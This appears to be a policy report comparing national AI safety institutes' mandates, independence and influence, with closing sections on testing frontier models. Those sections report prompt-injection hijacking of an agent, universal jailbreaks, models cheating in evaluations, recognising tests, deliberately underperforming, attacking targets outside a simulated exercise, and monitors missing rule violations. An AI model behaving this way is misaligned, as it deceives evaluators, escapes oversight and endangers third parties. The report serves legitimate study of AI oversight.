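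Its staff shortage is a more serious problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while the British institute has over a hundred technical experts, though it has no laws to enforce. The Commission can hire outside evaluators, but it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. That could count against METR and Apollo Research, which both have agreements with developers.

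### How the Commission chose its scientific panel

The Office also has a panel of independent scientists who can warn it about a dangerous model. The Commission advertised for 60 experts in June 2025 and appointed them in June 2026, two months before its powers took effect.

Nationality partly determined who got a seat on the panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires one to three experts from each EU country and from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, as long as enough qualified people apply. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. These rules make it harder for a few large countries to dominate, but they also exclude the fourth-best French applicant in favor of a weaker one from a country with few candidates.

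The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists members including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

During their two-year terms, members must not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The rules do not bar former employees of AI developers.

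They are also less clear about a member whose employer works with one. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Nothing suggests that this has affected the panel's work, and a ban on all such ties would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office and the Commission's research centre run together, is responsible for identifying and managing conflicts.

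The conflict-of-interest rules cover independence from the Commission in much less detail. The Commission selects the members, decides whether to renew their terms and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. Members have some protection because the Commission can dismiss them only on certain grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a breach of confidentiality.

One panel member, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, is also the Office's lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). His expertise is useful to both bodies, but if the panel warned the Office about a model the Office had already examined, he could have been involved in both the examination and the warning.

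Panel members have already contributed to enforcement by supplying questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel does not yet seem to have used its strongest power, which is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that the Office must consider.

### One alert from finding to sanction

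Article 90 allows the panel to issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel might issue one, for example, if a member saw test results suggesting that a chatbot on sale in Europe can guide an amateur through an attack on a power station.

The member can start drafting without permission, but the Commission pays only for tasks that the Office has requested. The member may also need the developer's test results. To get them, the panel member responsible for the task needs the support of 20 of the 60 members and must then convince the Office that the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.

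At least 31 members then have to vote for the alert. That threshold should stop a small group from using alerts to campaign against a company, but gathering the votes may be slow because the members have other jobs and live all over the world.

The Office has two weeks to decide what to do once it has a complete alert. It can ask for more information first, in which case the two weeks start when it receives that information. Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, and the panel's rules let the Office close an alert without acting, although the recital explaining the system describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*). The rules do not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although it must give reasons for refusing a request for documents, which is much less important.

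If the Office goes ahead, it informs the member states, and three panel members advise it. It would probably ask the developer for documents and then decide whether to evaluate the model. If it does evaluate the model and its testers confirm the danger, the Office can open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the developer then offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case. That might be the best result for the public, because the developer could fix the model in weeks. It would also let the Commission avoid a public fight with a powerful company, and outsiders could find it hard to tell which motive had prevailed.

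Alternatively, the Commission could order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. To impose a fine, it would open proceedings, send its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply. The developer could then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The courts can therefore correct a Commission that punishes too harshly, but making a cautious Commission act is much harder. After the first two weeks of the procedure, the Commission has no fixed deadline for deciding whether to evaluate the model, restrict it or fine the developer.

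### The forum, the board and national authorities

The panel shares its advisory role with two other bodies. One of them, the Advisory Forum, represents interests as well as expertise. Its members include companies, academics and civil society groups, with permanent seats for bodies such as the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). In November the members elected two chairs, one from a civil society group and one from a Portuguese AI company. The forum can advise on almost anything in the Act but cannot issue a qualified alert.

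The AI Board consists of member state representatives, who coordinate how their countries apply the Act. The Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but the Board cannot veto the evaluation.

Member states also enforce the Act by supervising most AI systems outside the Office's control, such as a bank's lending software built on another company's model. The Act required each state to name its authorities by 2 August 2025 and to give them enough money and staff. Article 70 requires these authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias".

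*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by Slovenia's regulator AKOS, explains which cases the 2026 amendments leave to national authorities. AKOS was a telecoms regulator long before it took on AI, and EU telecoms law already protects the heads of such regulators from arbitrary dismissal and stops governments from giving them orders about telecoms. AKOS therefore brings more protection to its AI work than the AI Act provides, since Article 70 does not mention fixed terms, dismissal or ministers' instructions. If a state gave the job to a new agency inside a ministry, the agency's independence would rest only on Article 70's one general sentence on the subject.

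Many member states were slow to set up their authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) lists delays in national governance as one reason for amending the Act. When enforcement began, the Commission published no count of compliant states, but it reminded them that enforcement would depend on authorities that were "properly designated and adequately resourced". Where an authority is missing, someone wrongly rejected by a lending program might have nobody to complain to. The case against OpenAI would be little affected, because the Office handles it.

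### An enforcer inside a political executive

Article 70 binds the national authorities but not the AI Office. The EU's treaties require the Commission to be independent of national governments, but they do not similarly protect the Office from the commissioners.

The Act gives the enforcement powers to the Commission, which created the Office by its own decision in January 2024 and can reorganise it. Only new legislation could remove these powers, so they are far more secure than the American centre's mandate. The officials who use them are less protected, because a commissioner who found the Office too strict could reassign its staff or leave a recommendation unsigned without changing the law.

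The Commission also promotes the industry it regulates. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, oversees the Office and has also launched a plan to use AI to "make our businesses more competitive around the world" (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*). Even the lead scientific adviser's job covers innovation and adoption as well as testing. Since most frontier developers are American, this conflict could make the Office too lenient with European developers and too harsh with their rivals. American officials already suspect the EU of targeting American companies, and the first two cases will not ease that suspicion.

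But trade policy discourages enforcement against American companies. The Commission negotiates trade for all 27 member states, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. After the Commission fined X that December, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the platform law, from entering the country. An official deciding whether to investigate OpenAI and the commissioners who have to approve a fine would all know this.

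The Commission is also seeking a global agreement on AI. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Commission hopes Trump will be easier to persuade after the Democrats' midterm victory. A large fine could spoil those talks, but a law the EU never enforced would do little to strengthen its position.

The Future Society, a think tank that the panel's vice-chair has led, and two other groups urged EU leaders in an open letter to use every enforcement step the Act allows, up to fines and removal from the market. The three groups also want the EU to check developers' claims itself, because the most demanding duties rely on what developers report about their own models. With 36 evaluators, the Office could check only a few models at a time.

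There is no public evidence that trade or industrial policy has changed a decision at the Office, but such influence would be hard to detect because a decision not to investigate leaves little trace. The EU could reduce the problem without creating a new agency by requiring the Office to publish its reasons whenever it closes an alert, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The commissioners would still make the final decision, but they would have to defend it against the written opinion of at least 31 scientists.

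## How mandates and independence compare across countries

The European Commission can require developers to give it access to their models, while institutes in most other countries have to ask for it. South Korea, Singapore, Canada and China gave all or part of the work to research organisations instead of keeping it entirely inside a ministry, and South Korea also wrote its institute into a national AI law. So far, neither choice has given an institute much independence or any power over companies, though both could in principle protect testers from interference by ministers.

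### South Korea's institute and the AI Basic Act

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 as part of ETRI, a government-funded research organisation for electronics and telecoms. The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* reported that ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, looked for the first director and hinted at hiring an executive from Naver, one of the country's main AI developers. The job went to Kim Myung-joo, who said at the launch, "We are not a regulatory agency". The same newspaper's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director* reported that the institute was short of staff because it was attached to ETRI, particularly for international work.

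The Korea AI Safety Institute has sections for policy, evaluation and basic research. Some of its publications have little to do with model testing. For its fourth forecast report, it analysed three months of news coverage and found that "governance" had become the most central term (*네 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표*, 2026). This finding is about public debate and does not help a minister judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

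South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that Korean officials described the act's safety duties for the most capable models as a world first. South Korea may be the first single country to have such duties, but the EU's duties had applied since August 2025.

The main change for the institute was a firmer legal basis. According to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the Act calls on the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" a safety institute, and the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists a separate article on the subject, Article 12. The minister would probably need the legislature to change the law before ending the work altogether, but seems free to move the work to another host.

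The Act also gives the institute's tests a possible legal use, because the science ministry, though not the institute, can now investigate companies and order them to correct violations. A company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order can be fined, but the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000, a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

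In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the technology policy think tank ITIF asked the legislature to also authorise the country's AI safety institute to test models already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. The legislature amended the AI Basic Act that December, but mainly to provide for other bodies, such as the presidential AI committee, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025).

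### Japan, Singapore, Canada and China

Twelve Japanese ministries and agencies take part in the country's AI safety institute, along with five related organisations (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which the economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee. This arrangement may make it harder for one minister to redirect the institute, but it may also slow decisions. Japan's 2025 AI law has chapters on general principles, basic measures, a national plan and a strategy headquarters, but none on the institute or penalties.

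The institute mainly writes evaluation guides and works on standards. It had about 30 staff in late 2025, when a draft government plan proposed to double that number "immediately", according to The Legal Wire. Its budget is unclear.

Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which works on testing, safe model design and ways to check online content. The centre has a S$50 million grant from the government's research foundation and its media and telecoms authority that began in October 2022. The Edge Singapore reported that the grant covers five years, so the centre will need new funding in autumn 2027.

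The grant averages S$10 million a year, but it began well before the centre became a safety institute and also pays for work on subjects such as digital identity. Counting the whole sum as AI safety spending, as some in Australia's budget debate may have done, therefore overstates what Singapore spends.

Canada's innovation department leads the country's AI safety institute, which has C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The National Research Council runs government-directed research, while another stream, of C$27 million, goes through CIFAR, a research organisation that funds scientists to pursue their own projects. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR's programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025.

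Scientists with CIFAR grants can presumably publish as other academics do, so part of the Canadian system has more freedom than a ministry would normally allow. But few of them are likely to see an unreleased model. A senior official told The Logic that when the institute opened, officials had not decided whether it would try to test models before release. Canada has since put C$1 million into the British institute's Alignment Project, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

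China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a coalition of existing laboratories and universities. It appeared just before the Paris summit of February 2025, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted it as an attempt to join discussions among the institutes, whose international network did not include China. CnAISDA's official address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University, and its Chinese name means "network" rather than "association", as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out.

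CnAISDA has no known power over companies, whereas the Cyberspace Administration of China makes binding rules. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls CnAISDA's emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. CnAISDA's importance may not last, however, because Geopolitechs expects a planned world AI organisation to replace it as China's main representative abroad (*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*).

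### Six questions for ten bodies

| Body | Who can abolish it? | Who chooses its head? | Who pays? | Who decides what to publish? | Who controls access to models? | What follows from a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Ministers | Ministers oversee the choice | Government, about US$90m a year | Government in law, largely the institute in practice | Developers, and briefly the White House | Advice to the developer |
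| US centre | The administration | Commerce Department, with White House interference | Congress, US$10m a year plus a loan | The administration | Developers, by agreement | Nothing automatic |
| EU AI Office | The Commission can reorganise it, but only a new law can remove the powers | The Commission | EU budget | The Commission | The Commission, by law | Orders, withdrawal or fines |
| India's institute | The IT ministry | Unclear | Government, amount unclear | Unclear | Developers | Regulators may act against a model's users |
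| Australia's institute | The government | Industry department | Government, about A$7.5m a year | The department | Developers, though a planned law would require checks | Advice now, penalties planned |
| Japan's institute | The government | Unclear | Government, amount unclear | Unclear | Developers | Advice |
| South Korea's institute | The legislature, though the minister can probably change the host | ETRI's president led the first search | Government, amount unclear | Unclear | Developers, though the ministry can inspect | The ministry can order corrections |
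| Singapore's institute | The government can end the designation | Unclear | Government grant, S$10m a year for the whole centre | Unclear | Developers | Advice |
| Canada's institute | The government | Unclear | Government, C$10m a year | The department, and scientists for their own work | Developers | Advice |
| China's CnAISDA | Government and members | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Developers | Nothing automatic |

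Most of the unclear answers are about who chooses the director and who can hold back a report. Governments have generally given much more detail about what their institutes will study than about how they will protect the researchers.

The British institute's budget is well over twice the combined budgets of the American, Australian, Canadian and Singaporean bodies. But governments fund every institute whose funding source is known, so a larger budget does not make an institute more independent of ministers.

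### Scoring formal independence

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi devised a way to turn answers like these into a number. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries, in seven fields from electricity to food safety. The index runs from 0 for no independence to 1 for full independence and has five components, each worth a fifth of the total:

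- **The agency's head.** Six items cover the length of the term, who appoints the head, the grounds for dismissal, other government posts, reappointment and whether the job formally requires independence. A five-year term scores 0.60 and no fixed term scores 0. Appointment by one or two ministers scores 0, by parliament 0.50 and by the agency's own board 1.00.
- **The management board.** The same six items apply to its members.
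- **Relations with government and parliament.** Four items cover whether the law states that the agency is independent, what it must report to each of them, and who can overturn its decisions.
- **Money and organisation.** Four items cover the source of the budget, who controls it, and who decides on structure and staff. Government money scores 0 and fees from the regulated industry score 1.00.
- **Regulatory powers.** An agency that regulates alone scores 1.00, one that shares the job with government scores 0.25, and one that only gives advice scores 0.

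Regulators scored 0.41 on average, and the highest scored 0.83. About a fifth of the cases scored 0 because a ministry regulated the field directly, without a separate authority. Excluding those cases raises the average to about 0.52.

By that rule, AI regulation scores 0 in both Britain and South Korea, because Britain has no separate AI regulator and a ministry enforces South Korea's Act. Comparing the two institutes requires setting the rule aside and scoring them item by item, which involves some judgement because Gilardi designed the index for regulators.

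The British institute's directors do not appear to have fixed terms, and ministers oversee their appointment, so both items score 0. No specific rule seems to cover their dismissal, which scores 0.33. The other three items score 0, so the directors' component is 0.33 ÷ 6, or 0.055. The institute has no management board of the kind Gilardi scored, so that component is 0.

Three of the four items on relations with government and parliament score 0, because no law states that the institute is independent, it is fully accountable to government, and ministers can overrule it. The fourth scores 1.00, because the institute has no formal duty of its own to report to Parliament and Gilardi counts such duties as limits on independence. The average for the four items is 0.25. The last two components score 0, because in law the government controls the institute's money, structure and staff, and the institute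 can only advise.

We give the Korean institute a range of scores because its director's terms of appointment are unclear and ETRI is neither a ministry nor fully outside government. For the low score, we treat ETRI as part of the government and assume the director has no fixed term. For the high score, we assume a term of under four years (0.20), treat appointment by ETRI like appointment by a board (1.00), and assume that ETRI shares control of the budget (0.33), structure (0.50) and staff (0.50).

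| Component | UK institute | South Korea's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.055 | 0.055 to 0.255 |
| Board | 0 | 0 |
| Relations with government and parliament | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Money and organisation | 0 | 0 to 0.33 |
| Regulatory powers | 0 | 0 |
| **Average of the five** | **0.06** | **0.06 to 0.17** |

Even the high Korean score is well under half the average for European regulators. Any advantage Korea has over Britain comes from ETRI, because the index gives no points for being named in a law. Article 12 would raise the score only if it also protected the director or stated that the institute was independent.

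A stronger British law would raise the score more, but only to 0.18. This assumes that Parliament would give the directors five-year terms (0.60), give itself a say in appointing them (0.75) and protect them from dismissal over policy (0.67). It also assumes that Parliament would declare the institute independent (1.00) and ask only for annual reports, for information, to government and Parliament (0.67 each). Three of the five components would stay at 0 because the institute would still have no board, no money of its own and no regulatory powers.

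That may undervalue such a law. A tester can publish an honest report without the power to fine anyone, and its director's job security may matter more than several of the items that would stay at 0. The index also measures independence only from politicians, so an industry-funded watchdog would get full marks for its source of funding, even though that is what most worries critics of such bodies.

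### Does independence on paper work in practice?

Gilardi thought informal independence was probably even more important than formal independence, but had no measure of it. Hanretty and Koop (2012) built a measure in *Shall the law set them free?* from the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in the same 17 countries.

As signs of political interference, they used how often a regulator's chief executive changed within six months of a change of government, and turnover, calculated as one divided by the average number of years that chief executives stayed. They put both on a common scale, averaged them and reversed the result, so that a higher score meant more independence. For formal independence, they used most of Gilardi's items but weighted them by how well each distinguished more independent from less independent agencies. They dropped four items that did not fit, including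 reports to parliament, which gives the British institute most of its 0.06.

The raw correlation between formal and actual independence was practically zero (0.03). Hanretty and Koop found a relationship once they allowed for the rule of law and for the number of political actors who could block a government decision. A typical difference in formal independence (one standard deviation) was then associated with a rise of about 0.2 in actual independence, on a scale where regulators typically differed by about 0.8. A one-standard-deviation difference in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had by far the largest effect.

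Hanretty and Koop illustrate this with Greece's financial regulator. To become as independent in practice as Germany's, it would need almost the strongest legal protection in the sample, and Greece would also have to become as law-abiding as Norway. They still recommend better statutes, because a legislature can rewrite a statute much more easily than it can change a country's attitude to law.

The finding is useful but fairly fragile. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of formal independence narrowly missed even a lenient test of statistical significance. Turnover is also an imperfect measure of independence, because a director who avoids displeasing ministers may stay for decades. Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 directors who had served at least 12 years and found little evidence of subservience.

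By this measure the US centre is an extreme case. It has had at least four heads in about three years, including an acting one, which gives a turnover score above 1, compared with a high of 0.73 in the European sample. A law protecting the director would probably have helped, but given how readily the White House intervened, it might have looked for a way round the law.

### Earlier comparisons of institutes

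The best-known comparison is the October 2024 study by Araujo and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It recorded each body's activities, funding and institutional model, but did not score legal protection or count published reports. Some of its entries are now badly out of date. It listed the British institute's funding as £100 million until 2030, but at its present budget the institute would spend that in about a year and a half. It also described the American institute as focused on safety, but the Trump administration has since removed that word from the institute's name.

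Araujo and colleagues anticipated a second wave of institutes that would put more weight on innovation, and India's fits that description. Their most important observation also still holds, since of the ten bodies in the table only the EU's has its own enforcement powers.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* reports on a small private workshop where experts discussed what institutes might do, such as testing models, writing standards or coordinating outside testers. It is useful for understanding the choices governments face, including how to handle classified material, but it doesn't measure what institutes have done.

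A more recent assessment, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), rates the British institute's resilience as "strained" because it has no basis in legislation and politicians changed its scope. That seems fair. The paper also counts two shifts in the institute's mandate in 15 months, but it seems to count the move towards security and the formal announcement of that move separately. It calls the international network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal", which was too pessimistic, since the network published joint guidance on testing that July.

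### Access, publication and stable leadership

Legal power to demand access is associated with better access, at least in the EU, where the AI Office sought more information after judging the companies' voluntary answers insufficient. A statute alone does not seem to be enough. South Korea's institute has one, but the ministry holds the power to inspect, and nothing published suggests that developers now give the institute more access than they did before January 2026.

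*Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that where access is voluntary, an institute's influence depends on political backing and industry cooperation. Money probably helps win that cooperation by paying for skilled testers. The British institute has the largest budget and the fullest known voluntary access to foreign companies' models. But the American centre also tests models before release, with only about a sixth of the money even including its temporary loan. The most likely reason is that the developers are American and have to deal with its government.

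An institute's legal powers and budget do little to predict whether it publishes its findings. The British and American bodies are both part of government and have no legal right to publish, yet the British body issued an embarrassing account of its own accident within a week, while the American one stopped releasing reviews of American models. The difference seems to come from how the two governments behaved. Being hosted by a research organisation may give scientists more freedom, but the Korean, Singaporean, Canadian and Chinese bodies are known mainly for research, guidance and meetings. None seems to have had to decide whether to publish a damaging report on a major developer against its government's wishes.

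Nobody yet knows whether a statute or an outside host keeps directors in their jobs longer. Hanretty and Koop studied 87 agencies, many with decades of history, whereas there are ten AI bodies and the oldest are three years old. The outside hosts also tend to have small budgets, so even a clear difference in results could be due to either the hosting arrangement or the budget. No government has yet combined a protected director, a legal right to examine models and a large budget in one body.

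South Korea could provide better evidence from 2027, when its ministry can start to impose fines. If developers then become more open with the institute while its budget and host stay the same, the law will be the most likely reason. Because the fines are low, a lack of change would be only weak evidence about what a stronger law could do.

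## Whether institutes have changed what developers and governments do

Safety institutes have found many flaws in frontier models, and developers have fixed some of them. It is much harder to show that this work has made anyone safer, because a developer may leave a flaw in place, and a flaw it does fix might never have led to harm.

### How an institute could prevent harm

Suppose a new model has a flaw that will cause serious harm unless someone deals with it. Five things have to go right for an institute's test to prevent that harm. The table gives an invented probability for each, assuming the earlier ones have gone right, so multiplying the five gives the chance that the test prevents the harm.

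| What has to happen | Fixes are rare | Everything else is perfect | Fixes are more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute gets access to the model | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Its testers find the flaw | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| The developer learns of the flaw | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| The developer fixes it or changes the release | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The change prevents the harm | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| **Chance of preventing the harm** | **0.07** | **0.10** | **0.33** |

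If developers rarely fix the problems they learn about, the institute prevents the harm only about 7% of the time, even if each of the other steps succeeds 90% of the time. Making fixes more common would raise that figure a great deal, whereas perfect access and perfect testers would barely change it. A government with more money to spend should therefore find out where the process usually fails before it hires more testers.

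The example leaves out two possible benefits. A developer may strengthen a model because it expects a strict test, and an institute can warn the likely victims of an attack even if the developer does nothing.

### Access and discovery

The British institute usually gets access to the models it wants. DSIT (2026), then its parent department, wrote in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. The department had set aside £240 million for it, apparently over the four years from 2026–27. The number of models tested doesn't show how many the institute requested but didn't get, or how many it tested before release. The reporting year also ended six months before the institute lost access for 17 days.

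Even testing every model before its public release would come too late for some risks, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's internal agents. AISI warned the prime minister in a letter dated 29 November 2026 that developers use their strongest models internally for months before any government tester sees them, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that summarises the letter. AISI has started to work on this problem, and in July 2026 it described how its staff attack the monitoring systems that frontier companies use on their own models, to see what the monitors miss.

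There is better evidence that the testers find flaws once they have a model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of tests, found that models' success rate on tasks they would need to master to copy themselves to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It also found that models succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

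To test safeguards, the institute measured how much effort its experts needed to "jailbreak" a model, or get it to answer requests its developer had trained it to refuse. For certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The testers still found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

That record is evidence of the testers' skill, but we can't tell from it how many flaws they missed. A better check is to hide a known fault in a model and see whether a second team finds it. The institute used this kind of exercise in 2025 to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests.

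Newer models are also making tests less reliable. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability. It had also found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changed how capable the agent appeared, so a test with a low limit may miss a dangerous ability. In 85% of the institute's test runs of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model recognised that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise this. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in ordinary use.

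### What system cards credit to each institute

Institutes usually tell developers directly what they have found. The public has to rely largely on system cards, in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. The table adds two more OpenAI models to Transformer's comparison of the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, and the pattern is similar.

| Model | UK institute | US centre |
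|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One section, on tests of safeguards against hacking | Not named among the testers of those safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | Several vulnerabilities | None |
| Mythos and Fable | Several vulnerabilities | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Two sections, on alignment and on monitorability | Not named in the headings on either subject |

The section headings come from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Monitorability is how well people or other programs can detect misbehaviour, for example by reading a model's written reasoning. A section heading shows that the institute ran a test but not how many flaws it found, so the four rows can't be added up to give a total.

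The American centre was responsible for one of the clearest examples of an institute getting a flaw fixed. The order in June to stop publishing reviews may have made developers less willing to mention the centre's work, so the cards may not show everything it finds.

### From a finding to a fix

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which could use websites on a person's behalf. Testers at the American centre found two security flaws in it. OpenAI's other protections seemed at first to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but the testers combined them with a hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take control of an agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let someone control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

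In this case, the centre had access, its testers found flaws that OpenAI had missed, and OpenAI fixed them quickly. But these were conventional software flaws, which engineers can often correct with a specific change. A jailbreak is harder to fix because there may be countless ways to phrase a forbidden request.

When the British institute tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a whole class of requests. The jailbreak produced prohibited material for every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in multi-step tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI later changed its safeguards, but the institute does not seem to have publicly confirmed that the final version stopped the attack.

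The institute found more vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6. By then, OpenAI's standard procedure was to reproduce each reported jailbreak, add a countermeasure and retest the model. The company had also used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. No institute can match that effort, but the outside testers still found gaps, which suggests that they look for different things than OpenAI does.

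It is hard to know who deserves credit for better safeguards. The 40-fold difference in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* may partly reflect the institute's advice, but developers were also working on safeguards for their own commercial and legal reasons.

### No release known to have changed

An institute's finding could also lead a developer to delay, restrict or cancel a release, but no such case seems to have been documented. The UK government says that the institute's work helps companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions", and some of those decisions may have been private. But a government that knew of a cancelled or delayed launch would have good reason to mention it.

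Several model releases changed in 2026, apparently for reasons other than the institutes' work. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The British institute also measured that ability, but no public evidence indicates that its results prompted the decision. The Trump administration took Mythos and Fable offline and delayed GPT-5.6, and the American centre played only a small part each time.

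OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly even though the British institute's findings had suggested that jailbreaks of the model might be more serious than those of Fable 5, according to Forkast, a trade news site. OpenAI argued that wide access would help defenders, because its tests indicated that the model was better at finding and repairing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. That may well be right, but OpenAI weighed this benefit against the risk itself, and the institute had no say in the decision.

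GPT-6 Astra followed the same course. Before its release, the institute tested the model in simulated hacking exercises. Another AI model simulated the computer systems, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could affect anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI's system card is dated 3 September and the institute's account 28 September. The institute had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the public version should be safer than the results suggest. Still, the unfavourable comparison did not stop the launch.

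### Whether fixes prevent harm

Nobody has published evidence that an institute's finding prevented a particular attack. Such evidence would be hard to get because criminals who give up on a well-protected model do not report their failed attempts.

Many fixes may only delay attackers. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Attackers can also turn to open-weight models. In July 2026 AISI reported that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If a closed model refuses to help with an attack, an attacker may be able to get similar help from an open-weight model about half a year later.

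Half a year can still give a hospital time to repair a weakness in its network before criminals have a tool that exploits it. The value of a fix therefore depends partly on whether anyone warns the hospital, and giving that warning is more the government's job than the developer's.

### Influence on government

The British institute's findings reach people in government who can warn businesses about AI risks. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially better at offensive hacking than any model it had tested before. That month, ministers sent business leaders an open letter warning them about cyber risks from AI, as reported in techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Anthropic had announced the model's abilities itself, so ministers might have written the letter without the institute's test. But the test meant they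 didn't have to rely only on Anthropic's description of its own product.

A second case came on 1 December, when the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest hacking exercise so far. Zero Energy simulates a company network that specialists had reviewed for security. Designers typically planted a way into earlier exercises, but this one has no deliberate weakness, so a model has to find one they missed. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences now. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result measures what GPT-6.2 Astra could do for someone who got round them.

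The institute's letter to Andy Burnham is the clearest evidence of influence at the top of government. Its directors used four pages to argue that AI companies were close to automating much of their own research, and that human oversight was not keeping up. Among the figures in the letter, as summarised by ai-monitor, were these:

- Each OpenAI researcher directed nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day the researcher worked, up from half a day at the start of the year.
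- AI models led 26% of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February.
- An automated system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work at Anthropic, and people read about 50 of them.
- When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known rule violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations look justified.

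The letter also stated that the length of hacking task AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five months. It added that the strongest models since then had improved faster still (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

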